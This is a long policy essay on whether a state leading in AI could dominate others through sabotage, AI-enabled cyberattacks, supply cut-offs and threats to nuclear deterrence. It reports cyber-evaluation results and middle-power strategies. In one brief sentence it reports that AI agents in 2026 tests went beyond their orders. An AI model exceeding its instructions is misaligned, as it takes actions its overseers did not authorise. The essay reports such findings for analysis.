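A run of computer failures in November 2026 illustrated how sabotage of public trust might begin. Within about a week, a fault halted air travel across the United States, a software problem interrupted some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and Microsoft's email went down. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computers and ruled out cyberattacks. The transportation secretary later traced the halt in air traffic to a badly configured router, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

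These explanations are plausible, and nothing in the reports contradicts them. But a saboteur would want the public to hear the same explanations after an attack. In a country whose old systems often fail, sabotage is easier to mistake for an ordinary failure. Travelers stranded overnight at an airport may also lose faith in the authorities whatever the cause, and a hostile power could encourage that distrust without tampering with any network.

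A superintelligence could write different messages for millions of people, learn which ones worked, and time them to coincide with real failures. Evidence from less capable propaganda is reassuring. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who saw posts from Russian influence accounts on Twitter before the 2016 election, and found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. A small group of users, most of them already strong Republicans, saw the great majority of the posts. Better messages might do more, but they would still compete with what people hear from family and friends and with everything else they read.

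The economic effect is also the hardest to estimate. Distrust might make people pay less tax, save in foreign currencies or refuse a vaccine, and each would reduce output. It might also lead a government to spend more on repairing old systems. Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said in December that members felt pressure to fix the outages regardless of their cause.

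### What could AI do in 2026?

In tests, AI systems could already carry out parts of these attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated network attacks with many steps. In their best attempts at one 32-step simulation, Mythos Preview and a version of GPT-5.5 took over the whole network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to solve a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

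Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. The institute measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means tasks get nearly six times longer every year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

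On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules reserved the rating for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company limited access to the full capability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60 per cent of them.

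None of these tests measures economic damage. The test networks also have no customers to report problems and no staff to disconnect machines. AISI is building harder simulations that include active defences, and their results should be better evidence about real attacks.

Officials have sometimes gone beyond the test results. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Senator Mark Warner made the most alarming claim at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), he said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours.

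The remark is therefore second-hand, but an essay in Persuasion stated that Rudd had "confirmed" it. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press. An unnamed official told the AP that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours during an authorised test, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly (KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). *The Economist*'s Shashank Joshi, whose article made the quotation famous, later wrote that readers shouldn't take it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* points out that no outsider had broken in.

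This episode shows at most that a 2026 model quickly found flaws in some highly secure systems with their owner's cooperation, which is still impressive. But a government that plans to rely on such a model could lose access to it. The NSA lost access to Mythos that same month, during the administration's dispute with Anthropic, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026).

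### Would AI help defenders as much as attackers?

The test could have been the first step in either an attack or a repair. Anthropic ran it under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software so that the owners can fix them before attackers exploit them. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a conference in May that people now take days or weeks to repair flaws, while models such as Mythos could find and fix bad code in seconds or minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that she saw a "huge opportunity" in these models.

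Others expect defenders to do worse at first. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted a near-term period in which "offense is uniquely advantaged". This seems right for existing software. An attacker needs to find only one useful flaw, whereas a defender has to find that flaw, write a fix and install it on every machine without breaking anything. Even if AI writes the fix in a minute, a hospital or power company may be slow to install it. In October 2026, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, one of the most widely used languages for building websites.

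In the long run, defenders have some advantages because they own the system, can read its code, and can have AI check it before anyone uses it. A program with no exploitable flaws doesn't become easier to break as attackers get cleverer. The experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think familiar security controls can contain most of the danger. Hensley's strategy for the Air Force also uses fairly familiar controls, including constant monitoring, repeated identity checks, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others.

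This debate usually assumes that both sides have similar AI. More than 100 cybersecurity experts made that point in a letter asking the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Mythos. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If followers are only four to seven months behind, as AISI found for open-weight models, their AI can find most of the flaws that the leader's can. An attacker would be left with only the flaws it discovered in those few months.

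The scenario assumes a much larger gap. A follower's AI might then check a system thoroughly and still miss a class of weaknesses that the leader's AI could find. The follower could respond by disconnecting its most important systems and running them with simpler machines. This would make hacking harder, though the leader could still bribe or deceive people and tamper with equipment before delivery. The change would also make the follower's economy less efficient, so the leader would have achieved part of its aim without attacking.

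### Can a covert campaign be fast, powerful and controlled?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that cyber operations can do as much as people fear. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that they work like older forms of subversion, by secretly turning a victim's own systems against it. An attacker has to find a weakness, learn how an unfamiliar system behaves, and avoid discovery. As a result, gaining speed, intensity or control tends to mean losing some of the other two.

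An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so the attack is likely to achieve little or go wrong. A more intense attack is more likely to alert the victim and may spread to systems the attacker wanted to leave alone. Maschmeyer concluded that the five Russian operations he examined against Ukraine mostly fell short of their strategic goals. NotPetya was intense, but Russia couldn't control where it spread. The attacks on the power grid took many months to prepare and caused blackouts lasting hours at most.

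Maschmeyer describes a tendency, and five operations by one country can't show that it holds everywhere. But his explanation also fits Stuxnet, which took years to develop, did limited damage and still spread beyond its target.

AI would ease the trade-off mostly by making sabotage faster. A superintelligence could do years of study in a few days, then practise on a simulated copy of the target. This preparation would also give it some control, but the simulation could be wrong, especially about people. No outsider knows exactly how a technician will respond to a strange alarm, or which other companies have quietly connected to a network. Using AI agents also adds a new way to lose control, since they may go beyond their orders, as some did in tests in 2026.

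Intense sabotage is hard to conceal. Better hacking can hide the cause of a blackout but not the blackout itself. A campaign large enough to halve a country's research output would leave visible traces in the economy, however skilfully the saboteur carried it out. The victim would notice and start looking for the cause.

### Blame, retaliation and losses at home

A search for sabotage might still fail, because slowdowns are hard to explain even when nobody causes them deliberately. Japan's growth fell from about 4 per cent a year in the 1980s to a little over 1 per cent in the 1990s, and economists still disagree about how much to blame bad loans, weak demand, an ageing population and slow productivity growth. If sabotage caused a similar slowdown, the country could spend decades debating ordinary causes such as interest rates.

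The saboteur would also need every operation to stay hidden. Suppose it ran 1,000 operations at a time for 20 years, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the saboteur. It would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a single year undetected, and about a two in a billion chance of getting through all 20. If the annual risk per operation fell to 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting 20 years would be 82 per cent. This calculation treats the operations as independent, but in practice, finding one would help investigators find others.

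No human intelligence service could count on a record like that. Perhaps a superintelligence could, by rejecting any operation that looked risky, but it would then do less damage.

A state could try to put the blame on someone else. When Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, they planted clues pointing to North Korea, but researchers saw through them within weeks. A sufficiently capable AI could plant more convincing clues. But if only one country had a superintelligence, other countries would suspect it of any brilliant attack, and might even blame it for accidents.

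A government also doesn't need courtroom proof before it retaliates. It could attack the leading state's power grid, using access obtained years earlier, or respond outside cyberspace. A superintelligence might find and remove the hidden access, and could certainly help with repairs, but it couldn't make the leading state's ports, pipelines and satellites immune to physical attack. The threat of retaliation is therefore a stronger restraint than the risk of being identified, provided the victim has enough power left and is willing to risk a wider war on a suspicion.

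The saboteur's own economy might suffer even if nobody retaliated, because poorer countries would buy less from it. The direct loss would be tolerable for a country as large as the United States, whose exports are about 11 per cent of its output. If every other country became a third poorer and bought a third less, American firms would lose sales worth nearly 4 per cent of output. Smaller trading countries would lose a much larger share of their output.

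Financial losses are harder to limit. In 2008, losses on American mortgages brought down banks in Europe, and a crisis that began in a rival's banks could likewise spread to the saboteur's own. Superintelligence would help the leading state predict which of its firms were exposed, and a state that produced nearly everything it needed would have less to lose. The leading state could also have its banks and pension funds sell their investments in the rival's markets before an attack, but other investors would notice the sales and ask why.

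## How could a leader coerce others by cutting them off, and what leverage have they?

A government that leads in AI can also openly threaten to stop supplying other countries unless they obey. Countries that ran their hospitals, banks and armies on its systems would have a lot to lose. But cut-offs have often done less than the governments behind them hoped, because the targets found substitutes or had something to withhold in return. To subjugate the rest of the world this way, the leader would need other countries to depend on it for nearly everything while it depended on them for almost nothing.

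### Where the power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries trade because both gain, so either can hurt the other by stopping, and the one that would lose less has power over the other. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany could have bought tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgaria would have had to find new customers for most of its exports.

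Hirschman thought the power to coerce a country by cutting off trade depends on how much that country gains from the trade and on how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. It also depends on who gains, because exporters who rely on the trade will press their own government to stay on good terms with the coercer.

A target has reason to give in only if being cut off would harm it more than obeying would, so a larger demand needs a larger threat. A government might drop a tax on foreign technology companies to avoid losing 1 per cent of its country's output, but it wouldn't surrender its independence to avoid the same loss. Ukraine lost about 29 per cent of its output in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and went on fighting, although it had a great deal of foreign help.

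Economic sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged about a third of some 200 episodes at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because in most of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded. Both counts may understate the power of threats. As Daniel Drezner pointed out in 2003, a target that expects to give in will often do so before anyone imposes sanctions, and those cases are easy to miss.

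Hirschman was mainly concerned with trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks, such as the internet and the banking system, in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it against countries it hardly trades with, either by watching the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting others out (the "chokepoint effect").

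The United States has used SWIFT, a Belgian organisation that carries messages between banks, both to gather information and to cut off an adversary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure and a European Union law, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Together with an oil embargo, this seriously damaged Iran's economy, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. This is one of the better results sanctions have had, yet Iran kept its government, its missiles and part of its nuclear programme.

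### What AI would add

An AI company receives whatever its customers type into its models, which can include a ministry's draft budget or a manufacturer's designs. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from users of its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. That is a reasonable precaution, but a government that obtained such records could learn a lot about other countries' plans. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can already use legal process to demand data that American companies store abroad.

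How much a cut-off would hurt depends on which part of the technology the leader withholds.

| What the leader withholds | When the harm begins | What the target could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Gradually, because existing chips keep working | Smuggle chips, use weaker ones or learn to make them |
| Cloud computing | Within hours | Move to another provider, if it has copies of its data |
| A model | Within hours | Switch to an older or weaker model |
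| A system that runs whole industries | Within hours, and it may get worse | Bring back human workers, if they still know the job |

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara lost its email and access to its own data, even though it was outside the EU. It sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

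Losing a system that runs whole industries would be much worse. If a country had relied on foreign AI for 20 years to run its ports, diagnose its patients and design its machines, it might have few people left who could do the work. Hirschman's painful adjustment would then take as long as training a new generation of workers. No country depends on AI this much today.

For some purposes, such as running a hospital, last year's model might do almost as well as the latest one. But Anton Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that this isn't true where AI systems compete directly with one another, as in hacking or financial trading. An army using last year's model would be in danger if its enemy had this year's.

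### Chips, magnets and retaliation

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that complied, and a year later the department tightened the restrictions. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023 after American lobbying.

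These controls were meant more to hold China back than to extract a concession, and they caused shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the controls also gave Chinese firms a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind the American ones.

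Washington then relaxed its controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how the government required a licence in 2025 for Nvidia's H20, one of the chips designed for China, and later reversed the decision. Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge because of the requirement, mostly for unsold stock. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the Chinese sales, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese firms from buying. In December Trump said that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. Hirschman had worried about lobbying by exporters in the target country, but Nvidia lobbied hard to weaken the controls from within the country imposing them.

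China's controls on rare earths worked faster. These metals go into the strong magnets that electric motors, missiles and robots need, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of them. The United States had imported only about $170 million worth of rare earths in 2024, so what a country spends on a good is a poor guide to the harm that losing it can do.

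The American government replied by restricting exports of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China. The two sides agreed in London in June to ease these measures, but on 9 October Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This closely resembled an American rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. The United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

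The United States was ahead of China in AI throughout this dispute, but its lead did not get American carmakers the magnets they needed, and China still forced it to bargain.

A target can reduce its dependence over time. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. Since China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan has reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60. That took more than a decade, and China could still do Japan great harm.

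### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. According to Brookings, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

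Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards so that the public could use it. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government imposed the export controls after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models).

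The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

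The order showed that Washington could cut off its allies from the best AI in an afternoon. It wasn't economic coercion, because the government demanded nothing from other countries and none of them could have regained access to Fable by changing its policy. The order also cut off American customers, but if a company verified its users' nationality, the government could target foreign users much more precisely next time.

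The suspension probably did little harm, since it lasted 18 days, Fable had been public for only a few days before it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. It mattered more politically. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella joined calls for European AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed, though some leading commentators thought the United States had hurt itself by pushing its friends away.

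The order was also part of a pattern. When Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April, its approved users included no foreign firms or governments, and Leicht writes that Washington intervened when the company wanted to add more users. By late May, a few American firms had been able to use the model for two months while everyone else waited. In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

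### How far did sanctions on Russia fall short?

Russia is the best recent test of what happens when rich countries try to cut off a large economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, disconnected major banks from SWIFT and stopped selling Russia advanced technology. The International Monetary Fund expected a deep recession.

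| | Growth in 2022 | Growth in 2023 | Output in 2023 (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF forecast before the invasion (January 2022) | 2.8% | 2.1% | 105.0 |
| IMF forecast after the sanctions (April 2022) | −8.5% | −2.3% | 89.4 |
| Russia's official figures, as later revised | −1.4% | 4.1% | 102.6 |

By these figures, the IMF expected the war and the sanctions to leave Russian output in 2023 almost 16 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The actual shortfall was about 2.4 points.

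Total output understates the effect of the sanctions, because the government spent enormous sums on the war and a tank adds to output without making anyone better off. Car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022 when foreign manufacturers left and parts stopped arriving. Growth also slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025. But the sanctions were meant to help get Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, and it did not.

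Russia coped with sanctions mainly because much of the world kept trading with it. China and India bought its oil, and Western chips reached it through companies in China, Turkey and elsewhere. The sanctioning countries also wanted Russian oil to stay on the market because they feared higher prices at home. A leader in AI would face the same problem if another country could supply a good enough substitute. If no other country could, Russia's experience would give much less reason to think that a country cut off by the leader would cope.

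### What the leader still needs

The United States leads in AI models partly because other countries make what it needs to build them. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Brookings also lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials from Europe and Japan.

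These are strong positions, but most of them would hurt the leader only slowly. Suppose the leader has been doubling its stock of AI chips every year, and its suppliers suddenly stop. It would have half as many chips as planned after one year and a quarter after two, but still roughly as many as when the supply ended. A country that loses access to a model is affected the same day. If each side cut the other off, the follower might have to give in long before the leader ran short. ASML could act more quickly, since its machines need regular servicing and it reportedly told Dutch officials in 2024 that it could disable some of them remotely. But those machines are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, so turning them off would hurt other middle powers first.

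Foreign suppliers aren't entirely free to use their leverage. American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, and ASML gets the light sources for its best machines from its own subsidiary in California. If the Dutch government told ASML to stop serving American customers, Washington could stop ASML from making those machines.

Factories are another source of leverage, because a drug or robot invented by an AI still has to be manufactured. China has much of this leverage. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in use, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan. Brookings concludes that Europe, Japan and South Korea should concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other systems where customers won't accept a Chinese controller however cheap it is, rather than try to compete on price.

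Those countries also have data from decades of running precise machinery. Japan's Noetra project, funded by 44 companies and organisations, is using such data to train models for robots. Firms can train a shared model without revealing their secrets to one another, because the model can learn from each factory's data without the data leaving the factory. However, Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 American chips, so the United States could delay it.

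Finally, AI companies want customers, so governments can threaten to close their markets to them. American technology firms have already changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market. But a government that shuts out the best AI also makes its own firms less productive, so this threat harms the country making it more than most other threats do.

All of this leverage may be temporary. A superintelligence could design other ways to make chips, and robots could build the factories, though nobody knows how long that would take. If replacing ASML took the leader ten years, the Dutch would have that long to trade access to the company's machines for something lasting.

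### Buy access or build a rival?

Almost all the proposals for middle powers assume that no such country can match the United States or China on its own, but they differ on how much dependence is safe.

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants middle powers to move closer to American AI. He argues that a country that makes its firms use inferior domestic models raises their costs, and then has to protect them from foreign competitors as well. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and successfully returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else. An ageing country that shut itself off while AI sped up growth elsewhere would find it harder each year to return.

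He recommends offering American companies sites, electricity and political support for data centres in exchange for access to the models they run. The companies need the computing power, and they would lose equipment they had already paid for if they broke the deal. A country that wants to do this has to be quick. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how soon a data centre gets its power matters more than taxes or energy prices. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

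The June order exposes a weakness in this plan. It barred people by nationality, so a French user would have lost Fable even if the model had been running in France. The American company could have kept using the French data centre to serve Americans. To gain any leverage, France would have had to threaten to switch the data centre off, which would have put it in an open quarrel with Washington.

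In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still win the race to adapt imported AI to their governments and economies. This fits the historical evidence that countries can gain a great deal from technology invented elsewhere. But Leicht and Ball list how to guarantee access to imported AI as an open question, and a coercer would attack that access.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is less committed to any one course. It uses "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interests, which is much broader than building a national chatbot. It offers four ways to get there:

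- **Specialise** in something others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML. This takes large investments in industries that may not turn out to matter, and foreigners may buy the best companies. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss.
- **Align** with one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has done this with the United States, using its money and energy to get good terms. But the junior partner is stuck if the superpower changes its mind.
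- **Share** infrastructure, research and bargaining with other countries. The members have to trust one another enough to act together.
- **Hedge** by using several suppliers and keeping the ability to switch. This needs a lot of technical skill, and may make all the suppliers suspicious.

Leicht recommends something close to alignment combined with specialisation, and acknowledges that this means deep dependence and some geopolitical submission. Chatham House thinks a country such as Japan or Singapore may do better by hedging, partly because it can adapt models that anyone can download. Leicht doubts that these models will stay close to the best closed ones, since followers have fewer chips and Chinese firms seem to be abandoning open releases. The lag measured so far is a few months, which favours hedging. If it grew to several years, a hedging country would still have several suppliers,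 but their AI would all be obsolete.

Building a real rival would be the surest protection against a cut-off, and the most expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June, Leicht estimated that it would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years. They could afford it, but he thought it probably wouldn't happen, because finance ministries would see no way to earn the money back and the United States could refuse to sell the allies chips. Present efforts are much smaller. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, Brookings notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure this year.

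### Could middle powers stand together?

Each chokepoint gives more leverage when combined with others, because a leader might find a way around any one of them but would struggle to replace them all at once. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, discusses an outline by Judith Dada in *The Economist*, in which the Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its memory chips, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

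The members would not share the costs equally. If the coalition stopped supplying chipmaking machines, Dutch workers would lose their jobs while Norwegians went on selling gas. The United States could offer the Dutch a private deal, and every member would know this before joining. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours small groups of countries that trust one another. Such groups would be easier to hold together but would control fewer chokepoints.

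The United States might act before a coalition forms. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led alliance of 24 signatories on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter was apparently aimed at an organisation that China launched in July 2026, but its wording could also cover a purely European and Japanese project. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

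Brookings proposes that middle powers pool what needs scale, such as computing and major training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results. It estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible public funds amount to tens of billions. It also advises them not to use their chokepoints to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. But leverage that a country has promised never to use is not worth much. This advice makes sense if the United States remains a difficult partner, but much less sense if it is trying to dominate.

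### Forethought's plan

Forethought plans for that worse case. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence under American jurisdiction, and thinks the United States might then produce 99 per cent of the world's output. Its plan has two stages, and only one needs to succeed.

In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI is improving rapidly. They insist on using the best models on the same terms as American firms, and on comparable access for their armed forces. They host data centres, use a lot of AI, buy shares in the companies and support American foreign policy, so that a refusal would hurt the United States. They also build factories, robots and power supplies, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. Forethought doesn't recommend that they develop their own frontier models, because it thinks catching up with the United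 States would be very hard.

It hopes that access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI companies may capture only a small part of the value they create. The rest would go to the owners of factories, brands and know-how, most of which are outside the United States. A rough calculation shows what this requires. If AI companies, all American, keep a share c of the gains, and the rest is spread in proportion to today's output, the American share is

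c + (1 − c)/4

The United States' total share of the gains stays below half as long as the companies keep less than a third. If they kept 20 per cent, the United States would get 40 per cent in total and other countries 60 per cent. Other countries are less likely to get most of the gains if AI and robots also replace the know-how and the factories.

Forethought disagrees with Leicht about what middle powers should do if the Americans refuse. It thinks they need a believable alternative, which only China can provide, and should be ready to sell China their chips and chipmaking equipment in return for Chinese AI. This could be a powerful threat if the race were close. But many of these countries rely on American troops for their defence, and Beijing has itself been considering limits on foreign access to its best models. They might break with Washington and get no better terms from China.

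Forethought also worries that the United States might keep its promises only until it had superintelligence. It proposes a "kill switch", an agreed way for the allies to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. The United States would have to agree to make itself vulnerable, and to stay that way after it could remove the switch. A government that trusted its allies enough to do this would be unlikely to cut them off.

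In the second stage, the middle powers use their remaining leverage to get the United States to build a superintelligence that will not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Forethought also suggests training the AI to guarantee the middle powers equal access to frontier models, which might keep them from declining even relative to the United States. In the optimistic version, the United States gives up only an option it didn't much want, and in exchange other countries cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

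Forethought itself raises the main objection to this. The promise binds the United States only if the government could never retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or send soldiers to destroy it. That would mean permanently handing over military and political power to a machine. The handover would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to check how the AI had been trained and also be confident that it would win a fight against the government that owned it. Forethought thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear point at which it becomes irreversible.

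In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected limits set by an American company, which suggests it would hardly accept foreign limits on what its most powerful weapon could do. Smaller requests might have a better chance. Forethought proposes that middle powers start by asking to see the rules that govern AI in the US government, and by arguing that military AI should comply with international law.

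If the plan succeeded, a world with several strong countries would have no single point of failure, and middle powers might press the United States and China to slow down a dangerous race. But Forethought acknowledges that success would also have drawbacks. War could be more likely, and dangerous weapons would be harder to control. Middle powers that recognized the importance of superintelligence might also speed up its arrival. The longer they waited to make their demands, the less the United States would need from them.

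## Could better AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country that had outgrown its rivals, sabotaged them and cut off their supplies would still face several rivals that could destroy its cities. As of December 2026, no known technology could reliably disarm Russia, China or the United States. A superintelligence might find a way, but the country that controlled it would have to locate nearly every hidden weapon, stop the few that survived the attack, and risk its own cities on a plan that nobody could rehearse. It would not have to do any of this against the roughly 180 countries without nuclear weapons.

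### What an attacker has to achieve

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. As long as the country keeps that capability, an attacker can win every battle and still lose its own largest cities. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examines how AI might change this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't push Russia far on anything Russia considers vital.

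Governments protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in silos and on submarines, and bombs and missiles for its aircraft. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies entirely on submarines. An attacker can try to destroy these weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down any missiles that are launched.

Suppose a country has ten submarines hidden at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The attacker's odds get much worse if the country also has 100 mobile launchers.

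| Chance of destroying each weapon | All 10 submarines | All 100 launchers | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

A single surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy estimates that a submarine can carry at most about 200 warheads. If ten submarines carried only 100 each, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would leave an average of 50 warheads intact.

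This calculation treats the ten hunts as independent, but real ones wouldn't be. An attacker might depend on a single detection method, with a 95 per cent chance of exposing every submarine and a 5 per cent chance of exposing none. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of complete success. But if the method failed, all ten submarines would survive, and the attacker might not find out until the submarines' missiles arrived.

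### The case for a decisive military advantage

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, each far smarter than the best humans, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country a few years behind would be fighting with weapons from an earlier era.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. It matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead but not exotic. It included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000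 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

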